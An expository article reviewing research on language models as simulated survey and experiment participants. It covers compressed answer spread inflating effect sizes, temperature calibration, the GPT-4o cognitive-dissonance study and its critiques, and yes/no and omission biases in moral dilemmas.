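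In the other eight studies the answers varied enough to analyse, and some of the effects were very large. People tend to rate an expensive scarf as a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even if the coat costs more. The d for this "less-is-better" effect was 0.78 in *Many Labs 2* and 9.25 in the model. A raw effect twelve times the human one would hardly fit on a rating scale, so most of the difference must come from the model's answers varying less than people's.

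A small standard deviation magnifies errors just as much. People think a student who has not prepared for class is slightly more likely to be called on (d = 0.18), but the model's answers went the other way (d = −2.49). Where the treatment made little difference to the model's answers, d stayed small. Reading about "consumers" instead of "individuals" lowered trust in others by d = 0.12 among people and 0.11 in the model's answers.

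Park and colleagues also found a case of false precision. When they asked for a political orientation, the model answered "strongly conservative" in 99.6% of 1,030 runs. If the runs were a sample of people, the margin of error would be 0.4 percentage points. But when they reversed the order of the options, the model answered "strongly liberal" in 99.3% of runs. It had nearly always picked the last option in both versions. Six of the nine "correct answers" they tested this way stayed the same when the order was reversed.

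The researchers also told the model to answer as a person with a random mix of age, race, religion, sex and education, and asked whether one may push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. The model still called it impermissible in all 982 runs, compared with 83% of people.

### Spread in newer models

Recent models with detailed personas give such near-uniform answers less often, though most models' answers still vary too little. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, gave four models the profiles of more than 10,000 Europeans who had answered a 2024 survey about artificial intelligence. The profiles included country, education, job, politics and life satisfaction. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's answers divided by that of the human answers, for three sets of questions.

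| | AI in general | Effects on work | Uses at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.33 | 0.97 | 0.56 |

The survey had no experimental treatment, but we can use the ratios to calculate how d would change in an experiment where the raw effect matched the human one. Claude's d on workplace uses would be 2.6 times the human value (1/0.38), and Grok's d on AI in general would be three quarters of the human value. More spread did not make a model more accurate. On all three sets of questions, Claude had the least spread and the smallest errors on individual answers of the four models, and Grok had the largest errors.

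*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) tested very detailed personas called digital twins. A digital twin is a model that imitates one particular person. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions on personality, mental ability, economic preferences and other subjects. They then ran 19 new preregistered studies with 1,784 of these people and their twins, and compared 164 outcomes.

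The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer differed from its person's answer by 25% of the scale's length. Personas with only 14 demographic facts were equally accurate, and answers from a prompt with no personal information were off by 27%. The twins' answers were also closer to the answers from that prompt than to those of the people they imitated. The long profiles did raise the correlation between simulated and real answers, from 0.15 with demographics alone to 0.20.

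Part of the missing spread would be missing even from perfect predictions. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues explain this with a standard formula, in which Y is a person's answer and X is everything in the profile:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

Var(E[Y | X]) is the variance between the average answers of people with different profiles, and E[Var(Y | X)] is the average variance among people with the same profile. A model that always gives its best guess for a profile reproduces only the first. If the profile explains a quarter of the variance, the best guesses have half the standard deviation of real answers. The conventional statistical models that D'Ecclesiis and colleagues trained on the survey answers behaved this way. They predicted individuals better than any of the four language models did, but their predictions had about half the spread of the human answers.

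This only partly fits the idea that language models predict what a person would answer instead of answering as that person. On AI in general, GPT-4.1 mini's answers had 85% of the spread of the human answers but a correlation of only 0.38 with them. The model's answers varied more than best guesses from these profiles would, and much of that variation was unrelated to the differences between the people.

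Small spread can also magnify an effect only when there is a raw difference, and the twins in the study by Peng and colleagues did not always show one. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to keep whatever option is already selected, in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one. They also did not show two other known biases in consumer choice. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had read about the classic experiment. The difference between the two experiments supports the textbook explanation of the raw effect, though a comparison of two designs is limited evidence.

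### Raising the temperature

When a model's answers vary too little, raising the temperature can in principle correct this exactly. For example, if the model's choices are 27% and 73% because the human log-odds were multiplied by five, a temperature of 5 restores the human split of 45% and 55%. However, many interfaces cap the temperature at 2, and the model's answers are rarely just a sharpened version of the human ones.

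The effect of a given temperature depends on the model. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) collected the first word that people and models associate with each of 490 cue words. People gave an average of 38.4 different answers per cue. At temperature 2, Mistral gave 33.8 and Llama 27.5, but Qwen, the largest of the three models, gave only 2.6. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model rated people's ability after reading sentences with "only" or "even". At temperature 1, it gave the highest possible rating every time the sentence contained "only". Nearly all the probability was on one answer, as with GPT-4o in the tests by Jang and colleagues.

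The survey models behaved similarly. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues reran GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini and Grok at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0 and found only limited differences. Peng and colleagues also varied the temperature and tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4.1 at temperature zero gave their best overall results, raising the correlation with the real answers to 0.23.

In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, a higher temperature brought the spread of a Qwen model's answers closer to the human spread in an experiment on ordering stock. In another experiment, where models had struggled to reproduce the human findings at the default setting, the higher temperature produced samples that agreed with those findings. The researchers allowed the model up to three attempts at a valid answer, because high temperatures can produce nonsense. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*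 (2026), low temperatures led to the same answer every time on some survey questions, while high ones increased the share of invalid answers, so the researchers settled on 0.9 as a compromise.

Even when a model's varied answers are valid, they may not vary the way people's answers do. People's answers to one questionnaire correlate with their answers to another, and random draws do not create these correlations. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) measured the correlations in three models, and in all three they moved further from the human values as the temperature rose above the default.

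Raising the temperature also pulls the average answer on a rating scale towards the middle, because it spreads answers towards both ends. Suppose a model gives the answers 1 to 5 with probabilities of 1%, 4%, 10%, 70% and 15%. A temperature of 3 increases the standard deviation from 0.70 to 1.22 and lowers the average from 3.94 to 3.48. In an experiment, this would usually change the raw effect as well as the spread.

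Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, found a way around this. They built personas from real people's answers about values such as religion and authority, and tested them on other survey questions in ten countries with models that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The personas produced more varied answers than a prompt that named only the country, but a large gap to the human spread remained. The researchers then adjusted the probability pₖ of each answer, where rₖ is that answer's value on the scale:

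qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × e^(βrₖ)

T widens the distribution as temperature does, and β shifts it back to keep the average the same. Abels and colleagues chose T by comparing the model's answers with human answers to all the other questions, and the adjusted spread was much closer to people's.

The adjustment has not been tested on experiments, but its consequences follow from the formula. It keeps the average in each condition, so it leaves the raw effect unchanged and corrects only the standard deviation. In the invented example, it would bring d from 4.0 back to 1.0. It would not correct a model's overreaction to the treatment, and it still requires human answers to similar questions.

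## Essays about Putin and the free-choice effect

Adjusting the spread of a model's answers doesn't help when the model shows an effect that people may not show at all. This may be true of an experiment on free choice and attitude change in *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote essays for or against the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and then rated him. Its ratings moved towards the position the essay had argued, and they moved further when the prompt had offered the model a choice. The paper appeared as a preprint in January 2025 and in the journal *PNAS* later that year.

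Psychologists call this method induced compliance. Under cognitive dissonance theory, free choice should matter because someone ordered to write the essay can blame the order.

### Two studies with GPT-4o

Study 1 consisted of 150 conversations with GPT-4o in the ordinary ChatGPT web interface in October 2024. The researchers asked for an essay of about 600 words as material for a future experiment. They told the model that it could freely choose whether to present Putin as a good or a bad leader, but added that they already had some essays of one kind and needed more of the other. People given the same nudge tend to write the essay the experimenter wants while feeling that they chose it. The researchers steered the model towards praise in fifty conversations and towards criticism in another fifty. In the remaining fifty, the control group, it wrote about the normal distribution (the bell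 curve).

GPT-4o then rated Putin from 1 to 7 on four questions. The researchers presented this as an unrelated task and told the model to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions". Each question had its own branch of the conversation, so one rating could not influence another.

Study 2 repeated the experiment with 900 conversations. In half, the prompt offered the same choice as before, and in the other half it gave an order, such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." The table shows how many points higher GPT-4o rated Putin after a positive essay than after a negative one.

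| Question | Study 1 (choice) | Study 2, choice | Study 2, no choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 1.54 | 1.46 | 0.98 |
| Effect on Russia | 2.14 | 2.08 | 1.53 |
| Economic policy | 1.17 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| Vision | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Average | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.04 |

Free choice increased the average gap between positive and negative essays by about a third. Both kinds of essay had a stronger effect, relative to the control group, when the model had a choice. For the four questions combined, Cohen's d between the two kinds of essay was 3.8 in Study 1. In Study 2, it was 4.2 with a choice and 3.2 without.

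Differences in essay quality are unlikely to explain why GPT-4o's ratings of Putin shifted more when it had a choice. Lehr and colleagues had another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin for clarity, positivity and two other qualities. Essays written with and without a choice differed little on these scores, though four scores from another model cannot capture everything in an essay. Adjusting for them reduced the choice effect only from 0.56 to 0.53 standard deviations. The negative essays were also slightly less negative when GPT-4o had a choice, yet it rated Putin lower after writing them.

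### The pilots and the other leaders

Before the main studies, the researchers ran 12 pilots. The essays shifted the ratings in all 12, but the choice effect was less reliable. It was clear in the first two pilots and unclear in the next two, one of which was about the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and had 20 conversations per condition.

The researchers then added a step in which GPT-4o had to confirm that it had, or had not, chosen freely. With this step, choice made a significant difference for Xi and for Egyptian president Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, though for El-Sisi only after positive essays. In the preprint, the Xi and El-Sisi studies are small pilots, and the main studies, which dropped the extra step, are about Putin only. The Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* instead describes the pilots as replications that confirmed the result.

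Another pilot suggests that some of the apparent effect of choice may come from the words "I insist" in the order. Some prompts insisted on a positive or negative essay, while others told GPT-4o that it had been randomly assigned to write one. Neither version offered a choice. The gap between positive and negative essays was 1.25 standard deviations with the insistent wording, 1.64 with random assignment and 2.15 with free choice. Switching from the insistent wording to random assignment therefore produced about 40% of the increase seen with free choice, though this estimate is imprecise because each condition had only about 20 conversations.

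### Whether the effect is larger than in people

Lehr and colleagues call their effects far larger than those in human research, but they did not give the task to any people. Instead, they compared their results with a 2011 synthesis of the dissonance literature by Kenworthy and colleagues. The comparison relies on standardised effects, which are larger when answers vary little.

One of the pilots shows how misleading d can be here. The researchers asked about Putin's effect on Russia in 15 conversations for each kind of essay. Free choice increased the gap between positive and negative essays by about a fifth, from 2.4 to 2.9 points, but d more than tripled, from 5.9 to 18.8, because the ratings hardly varied. In the El-Sisi pilot, two of the conditions each had no variation in ratings at all, so the researchers could not calculate d for the difference between them.

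The effects in the main studies also look more ordinary in raw points. Human experiments usually compare one kind of essay with a control group. Measured this way, d in Study 1 was 2.2 for positive essays and 1.8 for negative ones, and the raw shifts, averaged over the four questions, were 0.75 and 0.64 points. If we assume that people's ratings of Putin have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same shifts would give a d of about 0.5 and 0.4, which would not be extraordinary in psychology.

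### Essays supplied by the user

When GPT-4o rates Putin, the essay is still in its context window, and its praise makes further praise more likely. Lehr and colleagues call this a context window effect and accept that it may explain part of the shift. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*, quotes Lehr as saying that he had initially expected to find only this effect. The researchers argue that the effect of choice needs another explanation, because the essays are just as positive whether or not the model chose to write them. They conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, but the ratings alone cannot support a claim that large.

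Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reject this reasoning. They point out that everything a model produces depends on its context window, so a context window effect is not an alternative to other explanations. The sentence that offers a choice is also in the window. Small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can greatly alter a model's answers, and nobody treats this as a sign of a self.

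They also repeated Study 1 three times, varying whether GPT-4o wrote the essay, as before, or the user supplied it. One repeat used the chat interface and another used the programming interface. The third put all the messages and the essay in a single block of text, with a label naming either the model or the user as the essay's author. The ratings moved towards the essay's position in every condition.

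This result shows that a model doesn't have to write an essay to be influenced by it. Dissonance theory can't explain the shift after a user's essay, because the model has done nothing that could clash with its opinion. In the original data, GPT-4o's rating of Putin's effect on Russia was already on the negative side of the scale after the control essay, at 3.0. Writing a negative essay lowered it to 2.4, which the theory also can't explain, because the essay didn't conflict with the model's opinion.

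However, Cummins and colleagues varied who wrote the essay but did not vary whether the model had a choice. They also report a shift in every condition, but this does not show that the shifts were equal. Their experiments therefore explain the part of the effect that Lehr and colleagues had mostly conceded. Their only argument against the extra third under free choice is the general one that models are sensitive to wording.

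In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues reject the charge that they treated GPT-4o as human. They say they had described the model as mimicking dissonance and had stated that their results do not indicate sentience. They also present new data that, in their view, invalidate the critics' evidence.

An experiment can distinguish between the two positions by varying both who writes the essay and whether the model is offered a choice. In one condition, the prompt offers a choice of essay, but the user then supplies the text. If the offer still increases the shift, its wording is enough to explain the effect. If the offer matters only when the model writes the essay itself, the comparison with human dissonance becomes more plausible.

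### The same experiment in 39 laboratories

Whatever causes the choice effect in GPT-4o, it is doubtful that people show it. In a well-known human study from 1983, Croyle and Cooper had students write in favour of banning alcohol on campus. Those who wrote voluntarily changed their attitudes more than those who felt forced. Each of the paper's two experiments had 30 participants, ten per condition.

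Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues published a much larger version in 2024. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, 39 laboratories in 19 countries ran it. Most of the laboratories told students that their university was considering a tuition increase. Some students had to write an essay in favour of the increase, others could choose whether to write one, and a control group suggested other topics for the university to consider.

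According to *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), students who wrote in favour of the increase were afterwards less negative about it than the control group, but having a choice made no significant difference. The laboratories recruited 4,898 people, and the main analysis included 3,822 of them, or about 1,274 per condition. In a simple comparison of two groups of that size, a d as small as 0.08 would be significant.

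| | Does the essay shift opinion without a choice? | Does free choice increase the shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Classic dissonance theory | Little or not at all | Yes |
| People in 39 laboratories | Yes | No significant difference |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes, by about a third |

GPT-4o matches the textbook effect of free choice better than people do, though not fully. About three quarters of its shift remained when it had no choice, where the theory predicts little change. That part of the result is closer to what the 39 laboratories found.

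The difference is also smaller than d makes it seem. After positive essays, GPT-4o's ratings were higher by d = 0.98 if it had been given a choice, but the raw difference was 0.25 points on a 7-point scale. With the assumed human standard deviation of 1.5 points, d would be about 0.17. The replication could still have detected an effect of that size.

### Criticisms of the replication

Several dissonance researchers doubt that the replication was a fair test. In one objection that Sleegers and colleagues discuss, Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones noted that students in the low-choice condition rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. If these students felt moderately free, they may have experienced dissonance too, and both groups would then have changed their attitudes by similar amounts.

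Sleegers and colleagues checked this against 61 earlier studies that had measured perceived choice. Perceived choice in their low-choice condition was indeed higher than in most of those studies, but it was higher still in nine of them, all of which had counted as support for the theory. Researchers also disagree about whether a little perceived freedom is enough to cause dissonance or whether the effect grows gradually.

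Pauer and colleagues suggested that modern participants feel free by default, partly because consent forms state that taking part is voluntary. They reanalysed the data and found that students who felt freer changed their attitudes more after arguing for the increase. Sleegers and colleagues replied that this analysis was not preregistered and that the correlation has other possible causes. For example, students with strong opinions may feel less free when writing against them and may also be harder to persuade. The correlation was also reversed among students who wrote about a neutral topic, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain.

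Other objections concerned the essays' length and the study's timing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Sleegers and colleagues doubt that anyone would have raised these points if the replication had succeeded. They do not claim to have refuted dissonance theory, since they tested only one of its methods. They also accept that the high level of perceived choice leaves some room for doubt.

That doubt also affects the comparison with GPT-4o. The order to GPT-4o was blunt, while the instructions to the students evidently left many of them feeling fairly free. A blunter order might have produced a choice effect in people too. The conclusion that only the model shows the effect remains provisional until a study gives people and a model the same instructions.

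### The textbook explanation in four premises

If the human effect is really absent or very small, GPT-4o cannot have learned it from people's behaviour alone. It may have learned it from descriptions of the experiments. This is the textbook explanation, and it needs four premises:

1. The training data contain many descriptions of the experiment and its result.
2. These descriptions make the effect look larger or more reliable than it is in people.
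3. A prompt with the experiment's materials leads the model to draw on these descriptions, even if the prompt does not name the experiment.
4. The descriptions influence the answer more than the other evidence in the training data about how people behave.

The first premise is very plausible for dissonance. Vaidis and Sleegers say that most psychology textbooks cover the theory, the Association for Psychological Science reports. Lehr told the Harvard Gazette that dissonance is not known to be embedded in language the way biases about social groups are. That may be true of everyday language, but a large model's training data almost certainly also include descriptions of dissonance experiments. Lehr and colleagues based their free-choice instruction on the ones used in those experiments, which would make it easier for the model to connect the two.

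The replication supports the second premise, at least for the role of choice. The other two are harder to check because they concern what happens inside the model, and Lehr points out in Dolan's article that OpenAI reveals little about its models. But researchers can still test the whole explanation's predictions without seeing inside the model.

If a model copies the published literature, it should show effects that fail to replicate in people. The free-choice effect fits this prediction, but it is a single case, and a model that overreacts to every difference between prompts would show it too. Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 produced significant results even where the original studies had found none, so there was no published effect to copy. A stronger test would use many findings, such as the 28 in *Many Labs 2*. A model that copies the literature should show the 13 findings that failed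 to replicate about as often as the 15 that succeeded, while one that has learned how people behave should show the failed ones less often.

Another prediction is that a model should reproduce published results less closely when its prompt no longer resembles the published experiment. The evidence is mixed. The default effect in Peng and colleagues' digital twins disappeared in a new design, but obedience in Aher and colleagues' simulations persisted when the story changed, and GPT-4 accurately predicted the results of unpublished experiments.

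### Reworded moral scenarios

Schröder and colleagues tested how much models depend on familiar wording. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.95 between people's moral judgements and GPT-3.5's across 464 scenarios. Schröder and colleagues rewrote 30 of these scenarios, changing the meaning of each but keeping most of the words. For example, a person who cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" in the original does it "to shave him" in the new version.

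The researchers randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the rewritten scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions, ten times each. The table's last column shows how far a scenario's average rating moved, in either direction, when the text changed.

| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, rewritten | Average change in rating |
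|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's average rating for the beard scenario rose from −2.9 to 0.5, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.9 to −3.8. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.6) and disapproved when the prisoners were rightfully convicted (−1.4). GPT-4o-mini rated both campaigns 3.8 or higher. It also rated closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito almost as negatively as closing it on an elderly neighbour.

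The near-perfect correlations for the original scenarios are less impressive than they look, because a model could correlate very highly with human ratings just by sorting the scenarios into good and bad. All 30 were clearly one or the other, with average human ratings at least 1.9 points from neutral. A high correlation is harder to reach on the rewritten scenarios because many are closer to neutral and some are bizarre. The fall in the correlations is therefore weaker evidence than the small changes in the models' ratings, which show that the GPT models mostly kept the familiar answer when a sentence looked familiar.

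This is consistent with the idea that models respond to a text's resemblance to other texts. But Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning while keeping the wording nearly the same, and testing the textbook explanation would require a disguised experiment that keeps the meaning in different words. A model could fail their test because it overlooks small but important words, and still recognise a classic experiment in any wording. For the Putin study, a disguise might replace the essay with a different task, such as preparing one side of a debate, and convey the choice without the phrase "freely choose".

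The scenarios also show that reliance on familiar text can make an effect smaller. If changing a word in a scenario counts as an experimental treatment, its effect on GPT-4o-mini's ratings was about a fifth of its effect on people's. Yet the model's ratings of the original scenarios were more extreme than people's, averaging 3.8 points from neutral compared with 2.9, so it exaggerated the difference between good and bad acts by about 30%.

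### Effects that are too large in the literature

If the textbook explanation is right and models copy published effects, the effects should also appear at about their published size. That size is often too large, as it was for the disease problem, though not for anchoring.

The history of induced compliance shows how published effects can become inflated. Sleegers and colleagues list about 100 earlier experiments, going back to 1967. About half had 14 or fewer people per condition, and none had a preregistered plan. With n people in each of two groups, a difference is significant at the 5% level only if

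d ≥ t × √(2/n)

where t is a cut-off that depends on the number of participants. For two groups of 14, t is about 2.06, so d must be at least 0.78. Suppose the true effect is 0.2. Only about 7% of such experiments would find a significant effect in the right direction, and the average d in those experiments would be about 1.0. If journals published only these, the literature would show an effect about five times its true size. Real journals are less selective than that, but the direction of the error is the same.

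If the older literature overstates the human effect, comparing GPT-4o with it understates how much larger the model's shifts are than people's. The low spread in GPT-4o's ratings has the opposite effect and overstates the difference. Researchers would need to give the same task to a matched human sample to tell which error is larger.

Copying inflated published effects would also not be enough to explain the model's standardised effects. Even in the extreme example, the average published d is about 1.0, roughly half the 2.2 and 1.8 that GPT-4o showed against the control group.

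However, copying a verbal description might explain the exaggerated effect. Textbooks usually say that people who chose freely changed their attitudes more, which describes the average participant but not how much participants differed. If every run of a model answers as that average participant would, the raw effect can stay moderate while the spread almost disappears, and d, which is the raw effect divided by the spread, becomes enormous. The textbook description would then explain why the free-choice effect appears, and the low spread would explain most of its standardised size.

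## Moral dilemmas and the preference for inaction

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared a base model with the assistant built from it and found omission bias only in the assistant. Both versions were trained on the same textbooks, so if descriptions of an effect were enough to produce it, both should show it. The paper is the best-known evidence that chat training can make an effect larger in models than in people.

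### Four studies of moral advice

The comparison of base model and assistant was the last of four studies. In the first three, the researchers gave dilemmas to people and to four chat models: OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models either to advise someone facing the dilemma or to answer as a person would. Each of these studies had its own matched human sample.

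Study 1 compared language models with 285 people from a representative US sample on 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide or report wrongdoing at work. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models endorsed doing nothing in the moral dilemmas more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. In the other nine, the models gave more altruistic answers than people.

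In Study 2, with 474 people, the researchers rewrote the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. Study 3, with 491 people, used everyday problems from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where users ask strangers to judge their behaviour. The models again preferred inaction in both studies, but Dolan reports that the matched sample of people in Study 3 did not.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none. The raw effect of inaction was therefore about 49 percentage points in the models and close to zero in people.

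When helping required action, the models chose the altruistic option 50% of the time, much as people did, but probably for a different reason. When helping required no action, they chose it almost 100% of the time. The average of about 75% fits a lean of 25 points towards altruism and another of 25 points towards inaction, which cancelled out in the first version and added up in the second. A researcher who had tested only the first version would have concluded that the models answered like people.

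### Telling inaction from "no"

Most dilemmas ask whether to do something, so a model that prefers inaction and a model that tends to answer "no" will give the same answers. Cheung and colleagues separated the two by reversing the question. 404 Media illustrates this with a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. Answering "no" to "Do you leave the call to help?" means staying on the call, but answering "no" to "Do you stay on the call?" means leaving it, so answering "no" to both is contradictory.

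The situation can be reversed as well. If the call has not started and you are already sitting with your roommate, helping her requires no action. Combining the two reversals gives four questions:

| Situation | Question | "No" means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. On the call | Do you leave to help her? | Not acting, not helping |
| 2. On the call | Do you stay on the call? | Acting, helping |
| 3. Sitting with her | Do you leave for the call? | Not acting, helping |
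| 4. Sitting with her | Do you stay with her? | Acting, not helping |

Someone who always wants to help answers yes, no, no, yes. Someone who always prefers inaction answers no, yes, no, yes, and someone who favours the word "no" gives that answer four times. Real answers mix these tendencies. In a simple additive model, the share of "no" answers is

P(no) = ½ + hH + iI + w

H is +1 if "no" means helping and −1 if it does not, and I is +1 if "no" means inaction and −1 if it means action. The unknowns are the preferences for helping (h), for inaction (i), and for the word "no" itself (w). Across all four questions, H and I each average to zero, so the average share of "no" answers is ½ + w. The average for questions 1 and 3 alone is ½ + i + w, so those two questions cannot distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no".

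In Study 2, the models tended to answer "no" even when this changed the decision. GPT-4o was the one exception, according to an earlier version of the paper by Cheung and colleagues. In the Reddit problems, reversing the question changed people's decisions by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points, or about two to seven times as much. These are unstandardised differences. GPT-4o must have shown a gap of at least 9.8 points, so its exception in Study 2 did not extend to the Reddit problems.

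### The word, its position and the verdict

A tendency to answer "no" could come from the word itself, from its usual position as the last option printed, or from a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes. To find out which of these matters, Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 dilemmas from the study by Cheung and colleagues, 19 of them word for word.

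Huang's questions came in balanced sets. The basic pair differed in one word, with one version asking "Do you APPROVE" and the other "Do you OPPOSE", so a consistent respondent who says yes to one says no to the other. Huang also asked each question with the answer options in both orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes". Comparing the two orders shows whether a model favors the word "no" wherever it appears or favors whichever option comes last.

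In another set, letters replaced the words, so the model might have to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. Huang swapped both the meaning of the letters and the order in which they appeared. Averaging over these swaps cancels out any preference for a letter or a position. Any remaining bias is towards the verdict itself, meaning that the model tends to accept, or to reject, whatever the question proposes.

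The table shows how the parts add up for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It gives the model's pull towards "no" when it answers without reasoning, in percentage points, where 100 would mean that it always answered "no". The right-hand column uses full rewordings of the question, as Cheung and colleagues did, instead of changing one word.

| | One word changed | Whole question reworded |
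|---|---|---|
| Pull of the word "no" | 40 | 58 |
| Pull of the last position | 33 | 36 |
| Total with "yes or no" | 74 | 94 |
| Total with "no or yes" | 7 | 22 |

Listing "no" first removes most of the bias, because the preference for the word "no" then works against the preference for the second option. When the answers were labelled A and B instead, Haiku showed almost no preference for either verdict, so its near-total bias towards "no" did not come from a reluctance to approve of things.

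GPT-5.4 mini showed almost no bias when it answered without reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna had a gap of only 8 points between the approve and oppose questions, but with letters it leaned 42 points towards one verdict. That lean fell to between 7 and 13 points when Huang reworded the whole question, with margins of error that included zero, so it may be specific to one style of question. Reasoning before answering reduced the approve-oppose gap by 31 points in Haiku 4.5 and by 70 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but barely changed Luna's.

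The bias also depends on how evenly balanced a dilemma is. Huang had the models rate each option on a numerical scale, which gives a preference θ between −1 and +1, and fitted the formula

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

P is the probability of choosing one course of action, and θ is the strength of the preference for it. The effect of the answer word is m, which is added for one form of the question and subtracted for the other. The smaller s is, the more sharply P changes with the preference. For Claude Opus 5 without reasoning, m ≈ 0.23 in size and s ≈ 0.22. In a balanced dilemma (θ = 0), the model would choose the same course 26% of the time under one wording and 74% under the other. When it clearly prefers that course (θ = 0.8), the figures are 93% and 99%. Moral psychologists pick dilemmas because the options are hard to choose between, and a slight effect of wording changes the percentages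 most when the options are close.

An earlier paper, *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025), had already shown how the effects of answer labels can be mistaken for moral preferences. Oh and Demberg used Llama 2 7B, a small chat model from 2023, to repeat an experiment in which a model decides whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. When they renamed the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. The experiment measures several preferences, including one between swerving and carrying on, and the new labels reversed nearly all of them.

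Huang tested none of the four models from the original study, so it is still unclear whether those models answered "no" because of the word itself, its position, a reluctance to approve or a mixture of these. Huang also did not test omission bias, which the approve and oppose questions cannot measure.

### Omission bias in 218 scenarios

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested omission bias on a larger set of scenarios. In one scenario, you hit a deer with your car and badly injure it. In the first version, a friend who knows how to put the deer down humanely is waiting for your decision, and the model has to say whether you will ask the friend to do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the model has to say whether you will stop them. Answering "no" to both means accepting the default outcome each time.

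The researchers used a language model to rewrite 680 ambiguous scenarios as pairs like this, and 657 of the pairs were usable. Another model then answered them as five kinds of moral philosopher, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian. The researchers kept the 218 pairs on which at least two of these philosophers consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Thirteen models answered these pairs without a persona, and the table shows eight of the models.

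| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

Lee and colleagues call the first column the omission bias rate. A model that answered at random would choose inaction in both versions 25% of the time and action in both equally often, so the rate needs to be compared with the second column. Ten of the 13 models, all but Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o, chose inaction in both versions more often than action in both.

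The rates are also higher than for an ordinary set of dilemmas. The eight models in the main experiment averaged 30% on the selected scenarios and 17% on a random sample of all 657 pairs. Using the philosophers' disagreement to choose scenarios was a good way to expose the bias, but it makes the 30% a poor estimate of how often the bias occurs in general.

The measure also can't separate a preference for inaction from the pull of the word "no", because "no" means inaction in every question, as in questions 1 and 3 of the roommate example. The rate therefore reflects the sum of the two, i + w. In Huang's results, the word "no" had a pull of about 70 points on Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it answered without reasoning, so some of that model's double inaction probably comes from the word rather than from a preference for doing nothing.

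GPT-4o's results are easier to interpret because, unlike the other models, it did not tend to answer "no" in Study 2. It chose inaction in both versions of about 13 scenarios and action in both versions of about 19, a difference that chance could easily produce. If it also had no tendency to answer "no" here, it had no overall preference for inaction in these scenarios. This does not directly contradict the original study, which used different dilemmas and prompts, but it suggests that GPT-4o's omission bias depends on the material.

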